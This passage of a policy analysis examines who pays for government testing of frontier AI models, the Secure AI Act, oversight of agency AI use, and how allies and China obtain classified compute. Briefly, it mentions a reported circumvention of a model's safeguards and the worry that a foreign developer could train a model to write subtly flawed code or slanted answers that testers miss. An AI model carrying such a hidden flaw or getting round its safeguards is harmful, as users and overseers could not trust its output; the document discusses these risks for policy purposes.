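The figure looks high for testing alone. If ten developers each released six models a year, and testing each one cost $800,000 as in the example, the total would be $48 million. Even if secret computing made each test ten times as expensive, the total would be $480 million. An agency's total could reach billions if it included new data halls, or the cost of using models to search its own networks for flaws.

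Trump's executive order provides no new money for the program and relies on funds Congress has already granted. The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear how agencies will pay for the order's new requirements. The NSA could have moved money within its secret budget, so the lack of a public funding request does not disprove the larger figure.

### Should taxpayers or developers pay?

Under the current program, taxpayers pay for the government's staff and any tests run on its own machines, while developers pay to prepare their models and to run any tests they host.

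The argument for charging developers is that they create the risk and earn the revenue. Drug companies already pay fees that help fund the government's review of new medicines. A bill of $800,000 would be trivial for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, but could seriously burden a startup.

The main argument for public funding is independence. A testing office funded by fees may hesitate to upset the companies that pay them. Taxpayers also benefit, because the NSA can use the same racks for intelligence work between tests. As long as the program is voluntary, charging for it would also give developers a reason to stay out.

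Leading AI companies have proposed a third arrangement, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers and charges them fees. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with the industry, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). Such a body could handle ordinary safety tests, but it would need accredited computers and staff with security clearances before it could run tests involving classified data.

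A sensible division would have developers pay for unclassified tests through a fee that rises with revenue. Taxpayers would pay for classified tests, because the government chooses how much classified testing it wants and can use the machines for other purposes.

### What would the Secure AI Act change?

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S.5061; U.S. Senate, 2026) on July 21. Warner argues that the worst national security failures often happen when the government recognizes a threat but doesn't act until after a crisis (Curi, 2026, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*).

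| | Executive Order 14409 | Secure AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | At least 21 days before commercial release |
| What the developer provides | "Access", in a form the order leaves open | The weights and the software needed to run them |
| Risks covered | Hacking | National security, the economy, and public health or safety |
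| Who develops the tests | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | A new board at NIST, with government and outside experts |
| Government approval before release | Not required | Not required |

The act would greatly increase the NSA's need for compute. If developers hand over weights, the agency has to run each model itself, possibly several at once, on whatever chips the model requires. Its testing provisions fund no new machines. They direct the NSA to use, as far as practicable, resources provided under Biden's 2023 AI order, which Trump rescinded in January 2025.

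The NSA would also have to give outsiders access to a "test-bed", a secure computing environment. Power companies, for example, could use it to check whether an unreleased model can break into their control systems. The NSA would subsidize the research, but other federal agencies would have to pay for their use. An agency with no secure compute could therefore buy time on the NSA's machines instead of building its own.

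A developer that broke the access rule would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over, then face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The fine would apply for as long as the model was on the market without the NSA's security guidance, but the bill sets no deadline for the NSA to issue it. King & Spalding also notes that the bill does not specify what happens if testing takes longer than 21 days, or how a company could dispute a result. Because the guidance is optional, a developer could still release a model after the NSA warned that it helps foreign hackers.

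Holding so many model weights would make the NSA a target for spies. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar concern about the voluntary program, which would gather sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems.

PolicySoup's bill tracker, *S. 5061 (119th)* (2026), lists the bill as referred to the Senate Commerce Committee, with no later action. Congress is very unlikely to pass it before it expires with all other unfinished bills on January 3, 2027. A bipartisan House draft would instead require the top developers to undergo independent audits twice a year, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). Audits might need less government compute, but auditors without access to secret information could not judge a model against it.

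### Does the AI test range exist?

There is no public sign of a test range. Trump asked for one in the unpublished NSPM-11 roadmap, if Congress provides the money, but did not directly order anyone to build it.

The NSA's hacking tests measure what a dangerous model could do in the wrong hands, whereas the range would probably test whether a model does an agency's own national security work reliably. The Navy, for example, could give two models the same simulated radar and radio reports, cut off one data source halfway through, and see which model detected that its information about the battle was out of date.

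A shared test range would let agencies that cannot afford their own server racks compare models before signing a contract or paying for chips. But the range would need the same scarce chips that analysts want for daily work, and testing on older hardware might exclude the newest models.

NSPM-11 required standard testing methods by October 3. These would save compute by letting one agency reuse another's results, when each might otherwise repeat the same basic tests before starting its own tests.

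### Who checks the agencies?

NSPM-11 leaves it to commanders and agency heads to make sure their use of AI is lawful. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objects that the memorandum gives them little guidance. Trump rescinded Biden's NSM-25 and its accompanying framework, which prohibited certain uses of AI, listed high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum steps for managing risk.

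EPIC is right that the public rules are now much thinner, but the new policy on AI in national security systems, due by September 3, must include reporting requirements. The White House text says the policy should match the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. The policy could restore some of the lost protections, but it is unclear whether officials have issued it.

EPIC also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although constitutional rights and privacy laws protect many noncitizens in the United States too. A presidential memorandum cannot remove those rights, but agency staff might design their checks to fit the narrower wording.

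Kosiba says people will "double-, triple-check" what the models produce, which takes a lot of staff. If a model flags 2,000 messages a day and a person spends three minutes on each, checking them all once takes 100 hours, a full day's work for about 13 people. Checking them three times would take about 38 people.

#### Congress and the inspectors general

The intelligence and armed services committees can question officials in secret, demand documents and withhold money. Inspectors general inside the agencies can audit programs and obtain records. These powers work best when an overseer already suspects a problem. Guariglia (2026), testifying for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that government secrecy keeps lawmakers and the public from learning when generative AI makes mistakes.

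Overseers also depend on agencies' own accounts of the tests they run. Without the records or a way to repeat the tests, the public cannot tell whether Warner or the official who contradicted him was right about Mythos breaking into the NSA's systems.

No congressional committee or inspector general has publicly shown that it can run a frontier model on classified data. These overseers could do useful work without a data center. An inspector who reran 1,000 of an agency's past queries, at 10,000 tokens each, would use 10 million tokens, which would cost about $100 at the price assumed earlier. The inspector would also need saved records of the original queries, the same version of the model, and the right to use the agency's machines, all of which are harder to obtain than the computing power.

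Congress could write those requirements into law. Warner's bill might let an inspector general, as part of a federal agency, pay for time on the NSA's test-bed, but its test-bed provisions do not mention congressional committees. An inspector checking the NSA would also be using the NSA's own machines, so at least for that agency, the inspector would need access to a copy of the model elsewhere.

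## How do other governments supply compute to their armed forces and spies?

For secret work, Britain, Australia and NATO mostly rent computing power located on their own territory from American cloud companies. France owns a classified AI supercomputer and has a contract with a French developer, Mistral. China's military buys servers and runs Chinese models on them, though it has also bought American chips.

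| | Who owns the hardware | Who runs it | Models it can host | Who could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Armed forces ministry | The ministry, with cleared French maintenance staff | The ministry's own and probably Mistral's | The US could block new chips |
| Britain | Amazon for the spy agencies; not public for the defense ministry's Google system | Amazon and Google, under British security rules | Probably Gemini for defense; others not public | The companies or the US government |
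| Australia | Amazon, under a government contract | An Australian subsidiary of Amazon | Not announced | Amazon or the US government |
| NATO's Google cloud | Not public; on NATO territory | NATO's communications agency and Google | Gemini | Google or the US could stop updates |
| Israel, services cut in 2025 | Microsoft | Microsoft | AI services in Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft, which did |
| China | The military and its contractors | Military units, institutes and contractors | DeepSeek, Qwen and other Chinese models | The US can restrict chips, but not installed models |

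### France: a supercomputer the state owns

France created a defense AI agency, AMIAD, in May 2024. That October the armed forces ministry ordered a supercomputer, later named Asgard, from the American manufacturer Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French telecoms company Orange. Ministère des Armées (2024) announced that the machine would be installed at Mont-Valérien, a military site just outside Paris, with no internet connection. Only French citizens with security clearances would maintain it, and defense companies would also be able to use it.

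The ministry inaugurated the machine in September 2025, according to AASSDN's *Innovation : AMIAD, une agence clé pour l’IA de défense*. Eleven months is quick for a classified system, but France was installing one machine at an existing military site, which is much easier than building several new data centers at once, as the Pentagon wants to do.

France already had a shared computing center for classified defense work. Its machine has 768 ordinary processors and has been in service since 2022 (CEA, *CCMD*). It suits simulations, but large language models run slowly without accelerators. Before Asgard arrived, AMIAD's director, Bertrand Rondepierre, said France had no large capacity for AI at the secret level (Ministère des Armées, *Bertrand Rondepierre*).

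The ministry calls Asgard the most powerful classified AI supercomputer in Europe. This claim is hard to check because the ministry gave no chip count when it ordered the machine, and other European governments say little about theirs.

#### Which models can France use?

In December 2025 the ministry signed a three-year agreement with Mistral, a Paris company that develops large language models. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* reports that the armed services, the atomic energy commission, the aerospace research agency and the navy's mapping service can use Mistral's models. Customers can install the models on their own machines. It is unclear which models, if any, run on Asgard yet. The ministry also built its own chatbot for staff in 2024.

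AMIAD does some of its work with Mistral and some by itself. Rondepierre told members of parliament in January 2025 that he had no reason to develop a product in-house if a company could supply it at the right quality, price and time, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2025). He made an exception for AI related to nuclear deterrence, where the state needs its own capability. In return, Mistral gets a customer that works with satellite images, which few of its other clients do.

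#### How independent is France?

France has more control than the other US allies described here, but it still depends on American hardware. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built Asgard, and no French company makes accelerators on NVIDIA's scale. The US government could not switch off a machine on an isolated French network, but it could refuse an export license for the next machine.

Rondepierre accepts this. He said it was "not realistic to want to produce everything ourselves", and that the aim was to understand the technology well enough to take over if France lost access to some of it. That goal is sensible for software but less convincing for chips, because making them takes a factory as well as expertise.

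In June 2026 France's armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defense AI an "essential security interest", according to AASSDN's *Intelligence artificielle : L’IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026). Under European law, the declaration lets the ministry use exceptional purchasing procedures, which Vautrin said could cut the time for some purchases from months to weeks. The ministry defines defense AI as AI built into systems for using or suppressing force, so the faster procedures may not cover an office chatbot.

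Money is a tighter limit. Rondepierre put the defense AI budget at €1.8 billion for 2024 to 2030, and much of that goes to weapons programs outside his agency. The Pentagon requested about 14 times as much for the AI Arsenal in a single year, but has not received the money.

### Britain: American clouds and a civilian supercomputer

In September 2025, Britain's Ministry of Defence hired Google under a £400 million contract to run an isolated cloud for secret work. The Stack's *Google follows MOD deal with air-gapped NATO cloud win* reports that Google won its NATO contract ten weeks later. Computer Weekly's *Google wins multimillion-pound contract to supply sovereign cloud services to Nato* calls the two deals similar. The British system can therefore probably run Gemini too, but the ministry has not published a list of models.

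Britain's intelligence agencies use a different supplier. The Financial Times reported in 2021 that MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, which intercepts communications, had chosen Amazon to host top-secret material on servers in Britain. The agencies have not said how many accelerators they can use there. If these servers have been as short of new chips as Amazon's American ones were in early 2026, British analysts may have had the same problem as American analysts.

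Britain also has national AI supercomputers, but they mainly serve civilian research. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 of NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips, more than twice as many as Venado. The government's AI Security Institute uses it to test models for dangerous abilities, which helps national security indirectly. There is no public sign that Isambard-AI or Dawn, its smaller partner in Cambridge, holds classified data.

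The government could in theory move part of Isambard-AI to a secret network, as Los Alamos did with Venado, but it would have to displace researchers and accredit a university facility. Buying a separate machine might be easier.

Britain has also benefited from its close relationship with Washington, through early access to a model rather than through chips. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Britain was among the few countries first allowed to evaluate Anthropic's Mythos, while other European governments were asking for access.

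### Australia: a top-secret cloud built by Amazon

In July 2024 the Australian government announced that Amazon would build a top-secret cloud for its defense and intelligence agencies, at a cost of at least A$2 billion over ten years. An Australian subsidiary of Amazon will run the three planned data centers, which will be at secret locations in Australia. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's equivalent of the NSA, leads the project for the government.

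The Australian government expected the cloud to be operating by 2027 and does not appear to have announced its opening. It has not named any frontier models for the cloud. Amazon offers Claude and other developers' models elsewhere, but each would need its developer's consent and Australian security approval to run on this cloud.

The budget limits how much AI the agencies can expect. A$2 billion over ten years is roughly US$130 million a year. If Australia spent it all on renting Grace Blackwell racks at the commercial rates given earlier, it would get between 20 and 41. Most of the money will presumably go on buildings, storage and ordinary software, so the real number is likely to be much smaller.

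Australia benefits from sharing a supplier with the CIA. It exchanges a great deal of intelligence with the United States, and software that works on one Amazon cloud should be fairly easy to move to the other. But a dispute with Amazon, or a US order to the company, could affect all three data centers at once.

### NATO: several clouds, few known AI chips

NATO's 32 members run their own armed forces and networks, while the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) supplies computing for the alliance's headquarters and joint staff. Google Cloud (2025) announced in November that the agency had bought an isolated cloud for classified work at the Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland. NATO and Ukrainian staff there study the lessons of Russia's invasion.

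Google promises the data will stay under the agency's direct control on NATO territory. According to Breaking Defense's *Joint Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025), the system includes Gemini and machine translation, though perhaps not every AI feature of the internet version. The center will have at most 74 staff, so one or two servers might be enough. Google expected to install the system "in the coming months", and neither side appears to have confirmed publicly that it is working.

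NATO's larger project is the Protected Business Network, a classified network for about 29,000 users. In July 2026 NATO's agency NCIA gave the consulting firm Accenture a contract worth about €200 million to design and run it until 2033, according to the agency's *NATO advances towards more agile and resilient digital infrastructure through 200MEUR contract* (2026). That is about €1,000 per user per year, excluding the clouds, which the agency will supply.

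NCIA's *Commercial Cloud Service Provider Marketplace* (2026) describes how the agency plans to buy commercial cloud services. The agency now uses Microsoft's cloud for 21 applications and wants capacity for about 120, from one or more providers. Its sample list of 18 items includes storage, databases, firewalls and ordinary virtual machines, but no accelerators or AI models. The agency says the list is incomplete, so it may add AI later, but it was clearly not estimating costs for a large number of AI chips. It expected to award the contract in January 2027.

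#### What do NATO's contract terms protect?

The draft terms show which protections NATO considers essential and which it will negotiate:

| Term | NATO's position |
|---|---|
| Immunity of NATO's data and handling of requests to disclose it | Essential |
| "Step-in" right, which usually lets a customer take over a failing service | Essential |
| Compliance with export controls | Essential |
| Termination of the contract and its consequences | Open to discussion |

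A step-in right would help if a supplier went bankrupt or stopped doing its job. It would help less if the US government ordered an American supplier to stop, because the supplier would have to obey and the contract requires compliance with export controls.

NATO also plans for leaving a provider. The sample list includes 20 days of the provider's help with moving out, or six applications a day if there are 120. Accenture and NATO's own engineers would presumably do most of the work, and the provider would have to help test the exit plan every year. Even so, 20 days of help would be very little in a sudden dispute.

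#### Is NATO becoming more dependent on American companies?

Tucker (2026) reports in *NATO's thumbs-up for AWS shows Europe still needs America* that in September Amazon became the first cloud provider approved to handle sensitive data for all NATO members. NATO's operational command has also adopted Palantir's Maven system. A common approval could save each member from assessing Amazon separately, but it also gives Amazon a head start over European rivals.

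Researchers at RUSI, a London defense institute, found in 2025 that NATO members disagree on what a "sovereign" cloud is. One government may accept an American company's data center on its soil, while another insists on a local operator. *Nato struggle to keep up with allies’ cloud adoption* (Hill, 2026) cites a Romanian commander who said NATO was behind some of its members in adopting cloud technology.

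### Israel: what happened when a supplier withdrew?

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defense ministry. This is the clearest public case of a company cutting off computing power that a foreign military was using.

On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that Israeli intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, gathered through mass surveillance, on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft (2025) opened a review nine days later, noting that its standard terms prohibit this use. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

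Microsoft reached this conclusion from its own financial records, internal documents and messages, without opening the customer's files. A cloud provider can therefore learn a lot about a customer from the bills alone, though probably not what the customer asks an AI model. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not get.

The cutoff was narrow. Microsoft kept working with Israel on cybersecurity and did not end all its business with the ministry.

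Microsoft's cutoff also came too late to do much damage. The Israeli military unit, Unit 8200, appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to The Guardian's follow-up in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Israeli military officials said the unit had expected the decision and backed up its data, Lawfare reports. They had an obvious reason to play down the harm, but the seven weeks between the first article and the cutoff were enough time to copy even a very large archive.

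The unit's AI tools may have been harder to replace than its recordings, because a customer can back up its data but not a model that runs only on the supplier's machines. If analysts had built their work around one of Microsoft's AI services, they would have needed a similar service elsewhere and time to adapt their software.

Israel had tried to prevent this kind of surprise with its other suppliers. In October 2025 The Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that the government's contract with Google and Amazon, known as Project Nimbus, forbids the companies from suspending services because of how Israel uses them. A government with enough buying power can thus make a supplier give up its right to cut off service in advance, though a small country might not get the same terms.

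### Could Washington cut off an ally?

The US government has already cut off allies' access to advanced models, though for less than three weeks. The Commerce Department's June 2026 export order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 covered citizens of allied countries too, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone. The company received the government's letter at 5:21 in the afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and announced the shutdown the same day.

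On June 26 the US government let "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic said it could now supply American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure, so allied governments had no obvious way to regain access through the exemption. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the whole order ended on June 30. Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*.

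The government's security reason for the order was that officials believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, which could have helped hackers. Anthropic considered the flaw minor. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the legal basis plausible but the facts unclear, and wants Congress to set standards for such orders.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) casts more doubt on the order's legal basis. The Commerce Department had said in three earlier opinions that using software remotely is not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. The department also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia to justify a restriction on every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Because the government withdrew the order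 so soon, the courts may never decide whether it was legal.

For an allied army, the effect of another such order would depend on where the model runs:

| Where the ally runs the model | Probable effect of a US export order |
|---|---|
| Over the internet, on the developer's machines | Access ends within hours |
| In an American company's ordinary cloud | Access probably ends within hours or days |
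| On an isolated network in the ally's own country | The installed copy keeps working, but updates and support may stop |
| On its own machines, with an open-weight model | Little or no effect on the model |

An isolated network therefore protects allies as well as secrets. The protection for allies weakens over time, because they would be left with an aging model and might have no American engineers to repair it.

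### China: what do procurement records show?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes notices of some of its purchases, which foreign researchers have used to study its chips and models. *Silicon Twist* (2022), a paper from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, identified 97 AI chips in public purchase records from 2020. American companies designed nearly all of them, and the paper found no orders for high-end AI chips designed in China.

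The United States began restricting sales of the most powerful chips to China in October 2022. Reuters reported in January 2024 that Chinese military bodies, research institutes and universities had still bought small batches of restricted NVIDIA chips, often from little-known suppliers. Some of the chips may have been in China before the restrictions began, and others may have been smuggled or resold.

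By 2025, China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) was showing more interest in Chinese technology in its procurement notices. That October, Reuters reported that a dozen PLA tenders issued that year mentioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek and one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Some contractors advertised that their systems ran on chips from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, while others still wanted NVIDIA chips.

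Chinese suppliers would find it very hard to refuse the PLA the way Anthropic refused the Pentagon. A 2017 law requires companies and citizens to support state intelligence work, and the Communist Party has many informal ways to punish a company. A US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military, but gave little public evidence.

#### How much do export controls limit the PLA?

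Export controls probably do more to limit how much AI China's military can run than to keep it from running a good model. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, its weights take up about 671 gigabytes. That is slightly too much for the memory of an eight-chip H100 server, but an eight-chip H200 server can hold them with more than 450 gigabytes to spare. A few smuggled servers could therefore support a small team of analysts.

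Providing AI to half a million soldiers, or training a new frontier model, would take thousands of chips, and that many are much harder to smuggle and hide. China can instead use more domestic chips, and in 2025 it told state-funded data centers to stop installing foreign ones. Huawei's chips are less powerful than NVIDIA's best. Chinese factories also cannot make as many chips as the country wants, but the government can give the military priority if supplies are short.

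The United States also loosened its own export rules in December 2025, when Trump agreed to let NVIDIA sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. China's military is not supposed to get the chips, but it buys AI systems from civilian companies and universities, so a chip sold for commercial work could end up being used for a military contract.

#### What procurement notices cannot show

A tender is only a request. The PLA may cancel it, the winner may deliver something else, or the equipment may never leave the laboratory. A bidder may also mention DeepSeek mainly because it is fashionable.

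The notices are also hard to count. The official who spoke to Reuters in June 2025 said procurement records for the PLA and the defense industry mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times, while Reuters' own search a few months later found 12 tenders. Both counts may be right, because the official included the defense industry and may have counted repeated mentions.

The biggest gap in the public procurement records is that they omit classified orders. If 100 public tenders were each for eight chips, the total would be 800, less than a third of the number in Venado. A single classified order for 10,000 chips would be more than 12 times that total. Procurement notices are therefore poor evidence of how much computing power the PLA has, though they are good evidence of what it is interested in.

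### Open-weight models: no permission needed

An army can download an open-weight model, carry it to an isolated network and run it there, usually without the developer knowing. DeepSeek released R1 under a license that allows almost any use, including military use.

Even a restrictive license may not stop a military from using a model. In 2024, researchers linked to the PLA's Academy of Military Science described a military chatbot built on Llama, a model from the American company Meta. Llama's license prohibited military use, and Meta said the researchers had no permission, but the company had no practical way to take the model back.

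An agency can use an open-weight model without the developer's consent, but it must still meet the other conditions for classified use. If it runs the model in a rented cloud, the cloud company can cut off its access, as Microsoft did to one of its customers.

Chinese models also raise a particular worry for Western armies, because a developer could train a model to write subtly flawed code or give slanted answers on certain subjects, and testers might not notice. An isolated network would stop the model from sending secrets to China but would not prevent flawed code or slanted answers. Allied agencies can choose open-weight models from elsewhere, including several of Mistral's. OpenAI released two in August 2025 and designed the larger one to fit on a single 80-gigabyte chip, such as an H100.

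Open models perform worse than frontier models, though the gap is usually smaller for large open models than for small ones that fit on a consumer chip.

### Which AI work can a country safely place abroad?

The United States has the reverse of its allies' problem, because its companies are building data centers abroad. In May 2025, Trump announced agreements for very large ones in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (August 2026) describes how the think tank will study which kinds of AI work can be done in which countries, and on what conditions.

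Companies have reasons to build data centers abroad. In the United States, connecting one to the power grid can take years in some places, and some counties have stopped approving new ones. Gulf states offer cheap energy, fast permits and money. Users also get faster responses when inference runs on machines near them, though training can happen almost anywhere.

Brookings identifies four main risks:

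- Spies or insiders could steal or tamper with chips, software or model weights.
- The host country's laws could force a company to hand over data or change how it operates.
- The host could use its control of an expensive site as leverage in a dispute.
- An enemy could attack the site, as Iran did with Amazon's data centers in March 2026.

The seriousness of these risks depends on the work, the operator and the host. Training an unreleased model in Dubai, for example, would put a company's most valuable secret in a region at risk of war, so much more would be at stake than in running a widely sold model there. Brookings has not yet ranked such cases or recommended rules. It planned to publish further papers over the following nine months, with funding from Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which builds data centers around the world.

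Brookings discusses the American fear that a country hosting data centers will gain power over American AI. The host may think it gains much less power. It can cut the electricity to a data center on its soil or send in the police, but this does not give it a working model if the American developer withdraws. Two countries can settle some of these issues by treaty. Estonia, for example, keeps copies of important government data in a Luxembourg data center that has legal protections similar to an embassy's.

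### A weaker model at home or a stronger one from abroad?

A country with no leading AI company can run an open or domestic model on its own machines, or use a stronger American model on terms set by the developer and the US government. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian defense institute ICDS, argues that European allies must be able to use advanced military AI without the United States. It calls on them to build "an entire European AI ecosystem", on the grounds that American and European policies on military AI are diverging.

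The stronger model is easiest to justify in cyber defense, where a year's lag matters most. Stanciuc reports that Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, told Politico that allies could use the same abilities as their adversaries if they moved first.

An army can also soften the choice between an American model and an open one by installing the American model on an isolated network and keeping an open one ready. If Washington then stopped all updates, the army would still have a frontier model at first. After about a year, the best open models would probably have caught up with the installed model, and the army could switch. It would lose access to newer American models, and that loss would grow for as long as the dispute lasted.

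This plan works only if the army controls the machines. At the earlier estimate of $8 million per rack, including its share of the building, ten Grace Blackwell racks would cost about $80 million, roughly the price of one F-35 fighter. Many medium-sized countries could afford that. Training a competitive frontier model would cost far more, and making the chips would cost even more. A complete European ecosystem, with its own models and chips, is therefore at best a project for the 2030s.

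Smaller countries may struggle to find enough engineers with security clearances to run even ten racks. They could share a site, but the partners would have to agree on who may see whose data and whose work comes first in a crisis. NATO members have not yet agreed on what counts as a sovereign cloud, and they would probably find it harder to agree on these rules than to buy the racks.
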